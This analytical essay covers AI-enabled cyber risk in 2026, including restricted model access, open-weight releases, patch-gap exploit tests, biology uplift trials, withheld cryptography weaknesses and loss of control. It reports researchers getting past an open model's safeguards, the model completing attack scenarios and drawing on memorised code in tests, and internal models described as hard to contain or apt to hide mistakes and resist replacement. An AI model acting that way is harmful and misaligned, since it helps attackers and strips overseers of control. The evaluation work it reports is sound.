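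Models can write patches, test them and explain them to the people who have to approve them. A company that runs its own software on its own servers might then fix a flaw within hours, because it can find the flaw, repair it and install the repair without waiting for anyone else. The argument is strongest for such a company and close to its weakest for a hospital that depends on a supplier's old equipment.

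Organisations also need time to start using a model; as one reader commented under Toner's essay, "Automation isn't automatic". They have to apply for access, connect the model to their code, learn which of its warnings to trust, and decide who will deal with the rest. If this takes six months and attackers catch up in five, the defenders never get to use their advantage. Toner's idea of building the best models into security products would help, because after the first installation a customer could get most of the benefit of a better model without repeating this work.

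Attackers have less to coordinate than defenders. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't. Mistakes also harm the gang less. If its new tool fails against one victim, it tries another, but a hospital that installs a faulty patch may shut down its own systems.

Attackers do not need the newest model when their victims have weak defences. Analysts told Fortune (2026) in April that public models could already carry out sophisticated attacks, sometimes within minutes. Anthropic says AI has removed much of the difference in labour and tools between state-backed groups and individual criminals.

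Many defenders don't have the better model. Anthropic acknowledges that millions of organisations and developers are vulnerable to cyberattacks, but in June about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview. The Cyber Verification Program is open to far more, including individual researchers and volunteers who maintain open-source software, but an organisation has to pay for the service and confirm that it has certain protections. For Defense Access, it needs multi-factor authentication and has to replace its access keys at least every seven days. From December 15, it can no longer use long-lived keys.

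These conditions are sensible because a criminal who took over a badly protected account would get the less guarded model. But the organisations that most need help are also the most likely to fail them. A small water company with no security staff may never apply. It could still get products that run Mythos in the background from a supplier it already uses, and the $35 million in credits that Anthropic has offered for securing open-source software could help it indirectly.

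Open-weight models also reach defenders who have not been approved for restricted ones. In July 2026, OpenAI accidentally attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, and Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. It didn't need anyone's approval to use the model, and no foreign government's order could have switched off a copy running on the company's own servers. GLM-5.2 helps with any cyber task, which makes it useful to criminals but also to defenders who have to study an attack quickly.

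Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web reports that Papadatos finds this overstated and thinks the industry shouldn't publish dangerous capabilities. The incident is good evidence that an open model can help a defender in an emergency, but weaker evidence that openness helps defenders more than attackers, because Hugging Face has far more AI expertise than most victims of cybercrime. A hospital under attack would probably struggle to set up GLM-5.2 in time. The open model may be no more useful to it than the restricted one unless a supplier has already built one of these models into the hospital's security software.

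## What happened in cybersecurity in 2026

Cybersecurity was the strategy's first real test. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld a dangerous new AI capability from the public. Selected defenders spent the spring and summer repairing software, and in late August a Chinese company made a comparable capability available to everyone.

### The start of Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7. It began Project Glasswing with twelve large technology companies, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. About 50 organisations had the model by late May, and roughly 150 more, in over 15 countries, later joined. Anthropic explained in its May 22 progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that it hadn't released the model to the public because no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse.

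Restricting a model makes little sense if attackers already have one as good. Epoch AI checked this in June by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: three to 13 months). GPT-5.5, which OpenAI sold to the public, was two or three months ahead.

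It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better than older models at finding flaws. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 organisations officially recorded, and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so defenders were also searching much harder. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners.

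The restriction kept attackers from using the model to build exploits, its clearest advance, while defenders mostly used it to find flaws, where its advantage was uncertain. Exploit-building did help defenders by showing that a flaw was real, which saved people from checking false alarms.

### Found, confirmed, fixed and installed

By May 22, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high- or critical-severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. Anthropic did not give the total number of the 10,000 flaws that partners had fixed.

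Anthropic itself also scanned open-source software, covering over 1,000 projects by May, and it publishes a running count of the results. The Cloud Security Alliance includes the flaws found in these scans in the partners' 10,000, but Anthropic counts them separately. The table's May figures come from the progress report and from Openwall (2026), a security site that quoted Anthropic's dashboard at the time. The November figures come from the dashboard, which Anthropic (2026) updated on November 2.

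| Flaws in open-source software | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Found by a model | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed by reviewers | 1,587 of 1,752 checked | 6,009 of 6,376 checked |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Fix installed by users | No count | No count |

The first row includes every distinct crash or suspected flaw, before anyone has reviewed it. By November, reviewers had confirmed 94% of the ones they checked. If that rate held for everything the models found, about 35,800 would be real. The true number may well be lower, because the reviewers gave priority to the most serious findings. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) adds that the confirmed flaws include duplicates and ones that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

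Some reported flaws are not among the confirmed ones. By November, Anthropic had sent maintainers 3,225 reports without the usual outside check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them. Many confirmed flaws had not yet been reported.

The share of reported flaws with a fix doubled from 6% to 12% between May and November, but the number of unfixed flaws almost tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers fixed 532 flaws in those 164 days, about three a day. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even with no new reports.

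This estimate is probably too pessimistic. Anthropic misses some fixes that maintainers release without announcing, and maintainers will never fix some of the less important flaws. Maintainers had also dealt with serious flaws faster, fixing 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity ones (14%) by May 22. Anthropic reported that fixing such a flaw took two weeks on average. That average presumably covers only flaws that already had a fix, which are likely to be the easier ones.

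Many open-source maintainers are volunteers who were already flooded with careless AI-generated bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that fix their own code had an easier time. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's security tool fixed over 2,100 flaws using Opus 4.7, a model on general sale. These flaws may have been less serious on average than those in open-source software, but the comparison suggests that control over the code mattered more than access to the restricted model.

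Nobody has published how many users have installed the fixes, and that number determines how many people are safer. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. The maintainers fixed the library, but each device's manufacturer still has to add the repaired version to its software, and the owner may then have to install the update.

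On June 8, in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier called it "weird" that almost none of the flaws in the early figures had a fix, and criticised Anthropic for asking the public to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to hide the details of unfixed flaws, because the industry's convention is to keep a flaw private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a fix comes out if that happens sooner. The convention is a much weaker reason for not publishing how many of the partners' 10,000 flaws remain unfixed.

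### Daybreak and the June executive order

OpenAI's Daybreak project also gave defenders early access to its models. In June, the company made its restricted model GPT-5.5-Cyber more capable and more permissive. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the model now outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, and that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without models like Mythos, often for less money. Having a second supplier was especially useful that month because the export control directive cut off access to Mythos 5 for two weeks.

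The US government set out its own hardening programme in the executive order of June 2, eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement. Section 2 of the White House order gave most agencies 30 days to act:

- The Department of War and the committee that oversees national security systems had to give priority to defending their own computers.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had to issue directives to protect civilian federal systems, and to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. Where appropriate, these could include the most capable models.
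- The Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, known as Gold Eagle, with AI companies and infrastructure operators that chose to take part.

The order also gave the government's personnel office 60 days to expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists.

Gold Eagle is meant to coordinate who scans which software, confirm the flaws, and decide which to fix first. Glasswing's figures suggest that something close to this was missing. If three companies scan the same library, its maintainer may receive three reports of one flaw. Anthropic had this problem even within its own reports, and in November it lowered several of its totals after finding many duplicates. A clearinghouse also creates a risk, because its list of confirmed but unfixed flaws would be very valuable to a thief.

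The order provided no new funds, only a request that the budget office look for existing grants that could support AI tools for detecting flaws. By then, detecting flaws was easier than fixing them, and maintainers needed help with the fixes. The order's deadlines were for starting work, and it set no targets for how many flaws should be fixed or how many hospitals should get help.

In July, Lawfare argued that governments should prioritize this kind of work over export bans and strict safeguards, because keeping dangerous models from bad actors was "an unwinnable battle". The government had little time left. Its 30-day deadlines fell on July 2, and an open-weight model with comparable skills came out eight weeks later.

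### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and held back the weights for two weeks. In *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), ChinaTechNews.com quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Z.ai said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work.

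Z.ai presented the release as good for defenders. The company said its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, including over 1,000 serious ones, and it offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded on August 17 by warning about open-weight models with such strong cyber skills.

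If Z.ai published the weights on August 28, exactly two weeks after the announcement, defenders' head start lasted 143 days, or about 4.7 months. Z.ai's delay accounted for 14 of those days, about a tenth.

Few defenders had all 143 days. Organisations that joined Glasswing in early June had fewer than 90, and everyone outside it had to rely on other models. Maintainers had little time too. Anthropic had made only about a third of its reports by late May, and a flaw reported after May 30 was still within its 90-day private period when the weights came out.

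Outside testers mostly confirmed that GLM-5.3 was very capable. On September 17, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues published their assessment for Anthropic on September 29. Ariel Blanco's Spanish-language account of it, also titled *GLM-5.3*, reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. On October 30, Japan's AI Safety Institute reported that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

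GLM-5.3 had caught up with April's best closed model but not August's. In Z.ai's own tests, it scored below Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building exploits. It beat both on CyberGym, but Axios describes that as a test of finding known flaws, and Epoch AI considers the benchmark nearly saturated.

The safeguards were much weaker than the skills. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, and the same techniques all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but a test by the security company Irregular supports this finding. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 realistic attack scenarios. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result so far for an open-weight model.

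In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that the testers examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. A model that remembers the original code can presumably spot what the testers changed, but that doesn't help it find a flaw that was there from the start. Such tests may therefore overstate how well models find flaws, though this doesn't affect the three completed attacks.

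### From published fix to attack

In October, Ament and colleagues tested the danger of the patch gap, the delay between when a fix is published and when users receive it. Their experiment imitated an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. For each of the six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, GLM-5.3 had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would steal a file from the computer of anyone who opened it, using only information available on the release date. GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions, for about $1,000 of computing each, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

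Ament and colleagues also spent around $100,000 on similar attacks against Google's Chrome, all of which failed. They don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since attacks with better instructions or a better open-weight model might succeed. They make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

The restricted models had recently shown that they could build exploits from fixes. According to Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Mythos Preview had built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox fixes, and eight more from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public. These results aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's, because Anthropic counted successes per fix and Epoch AI counted them per browser version. But in October, an attacker could download a model that had this skill.

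The experiment also shows that hardening can help attackers. Every published fix reveals a flaw to them, so a campaign that produces many more fixes also gives them many more clues. Defenders can reduce the problem by keeping fixes private until they are ready to deliver them, or by delivering them faster. Firefox and Chrome now both get weekly updates.

A weekly update schedule may still be too slow. Suppose each fix becomes public at a random time during the week before the next update, and an attacker needs two days to turn it into an attack. The attacker can strike before the update about 71% of the time. Daily updates would stop that attacker, but one who needs only 12 hours would still be in time for half the fixes. These figures assume that users install every update immediately, which they don't.

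### Black October

In late October, people began to talk of "Black October" after a rush of critical flaw disclosures, including ones known as PHP2Shell and GitLab. Lambert describes this as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. He also cites a Wall Street Journal report that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain, which he takes as a sign that the system is working.

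More disclosures don't necessarily mean more attacks, and they can be good news if defenders are finding flaws that already existed. Some of October's disclosures may have come from searches in the summer, since the 90-day private period for a flaw reported in July ends in October. But a disclosure creates new danger for anyone who hasn't installed the fix, and the Firefox experiment suggests that this danger now begins within a day or two.

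The biggest known loss of the month, the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, is poor evidence about open-weight models. Lambert warns that the crypto industry has a very long history of such hacks. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea, which has skilled hackers of its own. The attackers hijacked an AI tool, but it belonged to Binance. In The Jerusalem Post, the security executive Ori Segal argued that the hijacking was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

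Outages are even harder to interpret. The November outages could be evidence about attackers only if investigators traced them to an attack. An outage that an organisation causes by rushing to install a patch is a side effect of hardening. Many outages have other causes.

### Two explanations for the limited harm

By October 6, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert argued that day that the fears about Mythos had been exaggerated. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached the supposedly dangerous level and little had changed. He concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos's weights in April, there would have been more cyber incidents but the world would have been "more or less fine".

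The people Lambert criticized included Rob Wiblin, who had said in April that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted chaos because Mythos would let attackers find previously unknown flaws in nearly all software. Lambert regards such statements as predictions that events could prove wrong, and he expected that to happen.

By October 30, he largely stood by the argument but no longer thought "fine" was the right word for what was coming. He now described it as a forced and expensive change in how the industry works with software. He also gave more credit to people who had warned of a new era of instability without predicting a catastrophe. He still saw a large difference between technology companies having to work extra hard and public infrastructure going down. He pointed out that even the Firefox attack works only if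 the attacker gets the victim to open the page.

The other explanation is that defenders' head start limited the harm. Lambert judges what would have happened in April by what happened after August, but software had changed in between. Mozilla had fixed hundreds of flaws in Firefox, and one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many fixes as usual. An attacker with the same model would have found more flaws to exploit in April. Fasano and colleagues describe Glasswing's benefit in these terms, though Anthropic has an obvious interest in its own programme having worked.

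The head start can't be the whole explanation. Maintainers had fixed only one in eight of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by November, and GLM-5.3 beat every Firefox version in Epoch AI's experiment months after Mozilla's large clean-up. If repairs were the main thing holding attackers back, unrepaired software would probably have had more trouble.

Attackers may also have needed more time. Epoch AI needed over $100,000 of preliminary work before its attacks became cheap, and criminals had had the model for under six weeks when Lambert first wrote. Victims can also take months to notice a break-in. If attacks were still being prepared or had not yet been noticed, the quiet September is weak support for either explanation.

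GPT-5.5 was nearly as capable as an early version of Mythos Preview, and its public release in April caused no catastrophe. But that doesn't show whether publishing Mythos's weights would have been safe, because OpenAI could block requests to GPT-5.5 and ban users, and nobody could have done that with Mythos once its weights were public.

### What would tell the explanations apart

The most direct test is to have GLM-5.3 attack a hundred widely used programs as they were on April 7, and the same programs as they were on August 28. To use invented numbers, if it broke into 40 of the April versions but only 10 of the August versions, the repairs would have removed three-quarters of the danger from this attacker, which would support the head start as the explanation. If it broke into 38 of the August versions, the repairs would have made hardly any difference, and Lambert's explanation would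 look better. Epoch AI has shown that an outside group can afford to do this for a browser, although testing a hundred programs would cost far more.

Anthropic's records could provide a second test. For each flaw, the company publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the full description. When the private period ends and Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the code to confirm that the description hasn't changed. Investigators could compare these flaws with the ones that criminals have exploited. If criminals often tried and failed to exploit flaws that maintainers had fixed before August, the head start protected people. If they mostly got in through flaws that Glasswing had found but nobody had repaired, defenders didn't use the time they had. If they rarely exploited any flaw that the models had found, this activity had little to do with how much harm occurred.

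A third approach is to compare Glasswing's partners with similar organisations outside the programme. Suppose serious break-ins rose from four a month per 1,000 organisations before August to five afterwards among partners, and from four to eight among the others. Early access would then seem to have prevented about three break-ins a month per 1,000 organisations. But Anthropic chose partners with unusually good security teams, which would make the programme look more effective than it was. The partners' repairs also protect everyone who uses their software, including organisations outside the programme, which would make it look less effective.

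Knowing how many users have installed the repairs would help with all three tests. Companies such as Mozilla and Microsoft can count how many copies of their software are up to date, and could publish the figures monthly. Without these figures, even the exposure calculation can't be completed for 2026, because the lag was about 4.7 months but nobody knows whether hardening has finished or, if so, when.

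## Whether biology, cryptography and loss of control need a different line

A short restriction on a model that finds software flaws can be enough for a browser maker, which can repair them in weeks. But the same model also has skills in biology and mathematics, where defences take years to put in place, so the restriction could end long before vaccines are ready. A more capable model may also one day act against the people who run it.

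### How much AI helps a novice in biology

Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs knowledge, materials and practical skill. A language model can supply much of the knowledge but none of the materials, and it can only describe the practical skill.

Studies of novices have had different results depending on whether the task was written or done in a laboratory. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave small groups two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, and people who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model was dangerous, and released it under the stricter ASL-3 standard.

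The nonprofit Active Site ran a more demanding test that summer. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with the internet alone or with the internet and leading AI models. They had eight weeks in a real laboratory to complete harmless tasks that resemble steps in working with viruses. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet-only group.

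The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from AI, because so few people in either group finished. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and its chance of success was about 1.4 times the other group's in a pooled estimate, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The volunteers also used models from mid-2025. CAISI judged the open-weight GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, so anyone can now download a model that is probably better than the ones in the trial.

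Still, the gap between the two studies is consistent with hands-on skill being a large obstacle, and it is a reason to think that biology will lag behind cybersecurity. A model attacking a browser can run its code, detect a failure and try again within seconds. A novice in a laboratory may wait days to learn that an experiment has failed, and the model has only the novice's reports to work from.

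A small effect is less reassuring if one success could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 groups make an attempt and each has a 1% chance of success. The chance of at least one success is about 39%. If AI multiplies each group's chance by 1.4, it rises to about 51%. An effect too small for a trial of 153 people to detect could therefore add 11 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe. The real number of groups is probably much lower, but AI might raise that too, by convincing people that success is possible when they would otherwise have given up.

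Trials of novices are also weak evidence of how much a model would help people with some training. A biologist who works well in a laboratory but lacks one piece of specialist knowledge might gain more from a model than a beginner would.

### What an open-weight model will answer

CAISI asked GLM-5.2 and the public versions of American models a private set of sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered more of the questions than the American models, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than the other Chinese models. Publicly known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

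The test measured whether a model complied and how much detail it gave. It did not check accuracy, so a model that confidently gave useless instructions would have looked dangerous. But the test also understates the problem, because CAISI left GLM-5.2's refusal training in place, and someone who runs their own copy can remove it.

On a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 95.5%. The questions aren't about weapons, but the scores suggest that the two models have similar scientific knowledge. For a would-be attacker, the more important difference may be that OpenAI can block a request to GPT-5.5 or close an account.

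*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al.) points out that removing knowledge of virology from a model makes it less useful to terrorists, but also to students and to scientists who fight disease. Some of those scientists would be working on the vaccines that would make the restriction unnecessary.

### Biological defences and a lag of months

The biological defences in Toner's sketch run on very different timetables. The times below are rough.

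Screening DNA orders could be the fastest safeguard to put in place. Many laboratories buy synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers, who can check orders for dangerous sequences and check whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want them. Many large suppliers already do this voluntarily, so a government could make it compulsory about as quickly as it can write and enforce a rule. Screening also limits access to physical materials, which a language model can't provide.

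The American rule, by contrast, has been unsettled. President Biden's 2023 order on AI led to a framework under which federally funded researchers would buy only from suppliers that screen their orders. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and in May he gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The office missed the deadline. In early 2026, when no federal law required suppliers to screen orders from private customers, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to require it. The European Commission had proposed screening duties for suppliers in December 2025.

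In February 2025, OpenAI issued the warning about novices and known pathogens that Toner took as the start of the buffer. The United States did not settle its rules for screening, one of its cheapest defences, in the first year of the buffer, which is a much worse sign than a slow vaccine programme. Other countries would also have to make screening compulsory, because an attacker needs only one careless supplier.

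A government with money could probably buy a large stockpile of protective equipment within a year or two, depending on how much factories can make. Masks expire, so it would have to keep replacing them. Disease monitoring takes longer to build because it needs laboratories, trained staff and hospitals that share their data. Earlier warning of an attack gives people more time to use every other measure, though monitoring doesn't prevent the attack itself.

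Medicines take the longest to develop. Covid-19 vaccines reached the public about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was a record, and it drew on many years of earlier research. A universal flu vaccine, one of Toner's examples, has been a goal for decades and still hasn't reached patients.

Suppose open-weight models acquire a dangerous biological skill six months after frontier models do, and a restriction delays them by another six. If work on every defence begins when the skill first appears at the frontier, a stockpile that takes 12 months to build is ready in time, whereas without the restriction it would be six months late. The restriction makes little difference for a medicine that takes ten years to develop, since society is exposed for 108 months instead of 114.

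That could be a reason to restrict biological skills for a decade or more, if such a restriction could last. But screening, masks and monitoring together might make an attack much harder and an outbreak much smaller without any new drug, so a government would need to finish only these faster defences, not the slowest one, before relaxing a restriction. These measures also help against natural outbreaks, so they are worth buying even if the fears about AI turn out to be exaggerated.

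### Withholding a discovery in cryptography

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages private and proves who sent them. Much of it relies on problems that are easy to set and, as far as anyone knows, extremely hard to solve. A better way of solving one of these problems can weaken every system that relies on that problem.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government first. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the American post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to survive attacks by quantum computers. They didn't name any algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

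This is restriction and hardening again, but the companies are mainly restricting a piece of knowledge. They also took the familiar steps of tightening security around their most capable models and adding safeguards to stop public and internal models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography. The result itself is harder to guard than a model. A limit on outgoing data can slow the theft of a model's weights, but a mathematical idea may fit in a few pages or in somebody's memory. Nobody can revoke access to an idea or watch how people use it. A clever enough rival could also find the weaknesses without stealing anything, because they are in the mathematics.

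The hardening is easier in one important way, because the companies can keep the attack secret without withholding the repair from anyone. The replacement already exists and relies on different mathematics, so an organisation can install it without learning what is wrong with the old method. By contrast, attackers can tell from a published Firefox fix which flaw it repairs.

Moving to quantum-resistant encryption is difficult because it takes so much work. Cryptography is built into websites, payment systems, phones and machinery, and some of the equipment can't accept an update. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to make the move several years from now, but they now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an executive order had already moved the federal deadline from 2035 to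 2030. Google now plans to finish before its original target of 2029.

If another team found the same weaknesses in June 2027, the two AI companies would have just finished migrating. A federal system that took until the end of 2030 would be exposed for three and a half years. The harm would depend on how practical the attack is, which the public doesn't know. Migration also can't protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded under the old encryption, because the eavesdropper can read them whenever a good enough attack becomes available.

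The new standards may not be the last. On November 30, Anthropic published results on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. The companies say that this work is unrelated to the weaknesses they are withholding. The cryptographer Goldwasser writes in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that the proposed attack would need quantum computing on an astronomical scale to threaten today's systems. But Otto quotes Anthropic as "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. He also reports that the NSA's guidance treats the ability to replace cryptography as no less important than its strength. An organisation that learns to replace its cryptography quickly is better prepared for the next discovery, whichever standard it affects.

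Anthropic's two decisions, made within a few days of each other, suggest a sensible line for publishing research. A company can publish a result unless it threatens something in use, in which case the company can withhold it until people have had time to replace what it threatens.

### What could end the secrecy

The secrecy is most likely to end because somebody else makes the discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI reached their findings separately within months of each other, so a third developer with an equally good model might do the same. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites a source who mentioned estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind, which is shorter than most of the measured lags. Even if the lag is four to seven months, a capable open-weight model would arrive well before the federal deadline, and anyone could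 then use it on the problem.

Outsiders may also work out the secret from hints. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects several. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the algorithms the NSA flagged in its guidance that the discovery might be a way to attack a common kind of elliptic-curve cryptography without a quantum computer. Bruce Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that one such curve was "broken", a word cryptographers use more loosely than other people do. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both elliptic curves and RSA, the other main method, were affected.

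Some or all of this may be wrong. But every hint narrows an attacker's search, and the announcement alone showed rivals that there was something to find. Making the announcement was probably still the right decision, because organisations wouldn't have hurried without it.

Secrecy also makes the hardening more expensive, because an operator who doesn't know which algorithms are weak can't tell which systems to replace first. Soghoian worries about a panicked upgrade without the years of planning and testing that went into preparing for the year 2000. A hasty change can itself take down an important system. Naming the algorithms while withholding the attack would help operators set priorities, but it would also help attackers choose a target.

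The government may go further and restrict the research. According to Geo News, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused AI-powered work on cryptography at the NSA's request. The agency was considering security clearances for sensitive work, limits on what commercial users could do, and a first look for itself at significant findings. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the government was right to make such decisions about code-breaking.

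Goldwasser supports caution about disclosing a discovery that threatens systems in use, and closer cooperation among AI companies, security agencies and researchers, but she opposes slowing the research. She argues that people come to trust cryptography after it survives attempts to break it, and that nobody can keep mathematics inside a few companies or one country. Soghoian likewise told Reuters that there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but many cryptographers with no such company would say the same about open testing.

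Timing supports them, because the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, according to one of Reuters' sources. If a foreign competitor really was 90 days behind and kept working, a two-month pause would use up two-thirds of the lead. The agency that would get a first look also breaks codes as well as protecting them, and it might be tempted to use a weakness before helping everyone repair it. The government could also classify some foreign cryptographers' own work and bar them from seeing it.

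The NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement on December 2 that widespread use of these AI capabilities, including by criminals and adversaries, is "inevitable". On that view, secrecy can only gain time for the migration. A pause on research gains time only if rivals stop too, and it keeps defenders from finding the next weakness.

### When the model itself is the danger

The risks discussed so far come from people who get hold of a dangerous capability. A model might also act against its operators, or people might hand over so many decisions to AI that they could no longer take them back. Toner says her argument for adaptation buffers doesn't cover these risks. New technologies have often given criminals more powerful tools, and people usually cope by adapting over time. But they have no experience of machines smarter than themselves, so she is less hopeful that adaptation will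 be enough.

The lag offers no protection either, because the frontier model itself might cause the harm. The exposure calculation can therefore include only the warning time before the model exists.

Keeping a model from the public also protects people less against loss of control than against misuse. It reduces the number of copies and what they can reach, but the developer's employees still use the model inside the company, perhaps to write code or train its successor. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. According to her sources, internal tests had found these models hard to contain or control. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

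The report relied on accounts from more than two dozen people, and outsiders can't examine the models they described. But the companies didn't dismiss the problem in their replies. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Staff were also discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That is the usual restriction on a dangerous capability, but here it would leave the most exposed people just as exposed.

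Bernardi and colleagues apply adaptation to a slower form of loss of control, in which nobody intends any harm. Companies, governments and armies give more decisions to AI because it seems cheaper or better. As the work gets harder for people to follow, they use other AI systems to check it. Eventually AI makes important decisions on a large scale and nobody can effectively oversee them. The AI might make better decisions than people on average but still make some that are much worse. People might also lose the skills they would need to take over again. If the systems' goals conflicted with human ones, the result could be catastrophic.

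Their examples follow the same framework as their measures against cyberterrorism:

- For avoidance, governments could forbid automated decisions in some industries and public offices until the systems had proved trustworthy, as they require trials of new medicines.
- For defence, laws could require a human to approve certain decisions. The authors cite an American bill from 2023 on the launch of nuclear weapons. Auditors could check important AI decisions before anyone acted on them, other people could try to fool the auditors, and the law could protect employees who reported problems.
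- For remedy, an agency could remove a harmful AI system from a critical role, rather as competition authorities act against companies, and institutions could share reports of failures.

These measures look useful while people are still in charge, as does Trump and Xi's promise to keep humans in military decisions. Competition is the main obstacle, because a company that waits for human approval may lose business to one that doesn't. A person who approves hundreds of decisions a day may also stop reading them.

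The remedies are the weakest part. Removing a harmful AI system works only if people notice the harm, agree on its cause and can still switch the system off. A capable enough system working against them might hide its mistakes or make itself hard to replace. The paper also calls for large investments in making AI act as people wish even where nobody can supervise it properly. That would change the AI rather than the society around it, which suggests that adaptation can do little by itself.

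### Separate lines for one model

The differences between the fields are too large for one threshold and one end date.

| Field | What someone would restrict | What could justify relaxing the restriction | When that might happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Models that build exploits reliably | Users have installed the important repairs | Weeks for a browser, years for old infrastructure |
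| Biology | Models that give real help with making a pathogen | Screening, stockpiles and monitoring work | A few years if governments start now |
| Cryptography | Unpublished attacks, and models that can find more | Important systems use newer methods | 2027 for two AI companies, about 2030 for federal agencies |
| Loss of control | Training and internal use, as well as release | Good evidence that people can control the model | Unknown |

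Separate lines would need separate tests, and good biology tests are slow. Active Site ran its trial in the summer of 2025 and published the results the following February. Open-weight models take about that long to catch up, so a government that waited for such a trial before every decision would often act too late. It could instead use quicker written tests to restrict a model provisionally and laboratory trials to decide whether to keep the restriction.

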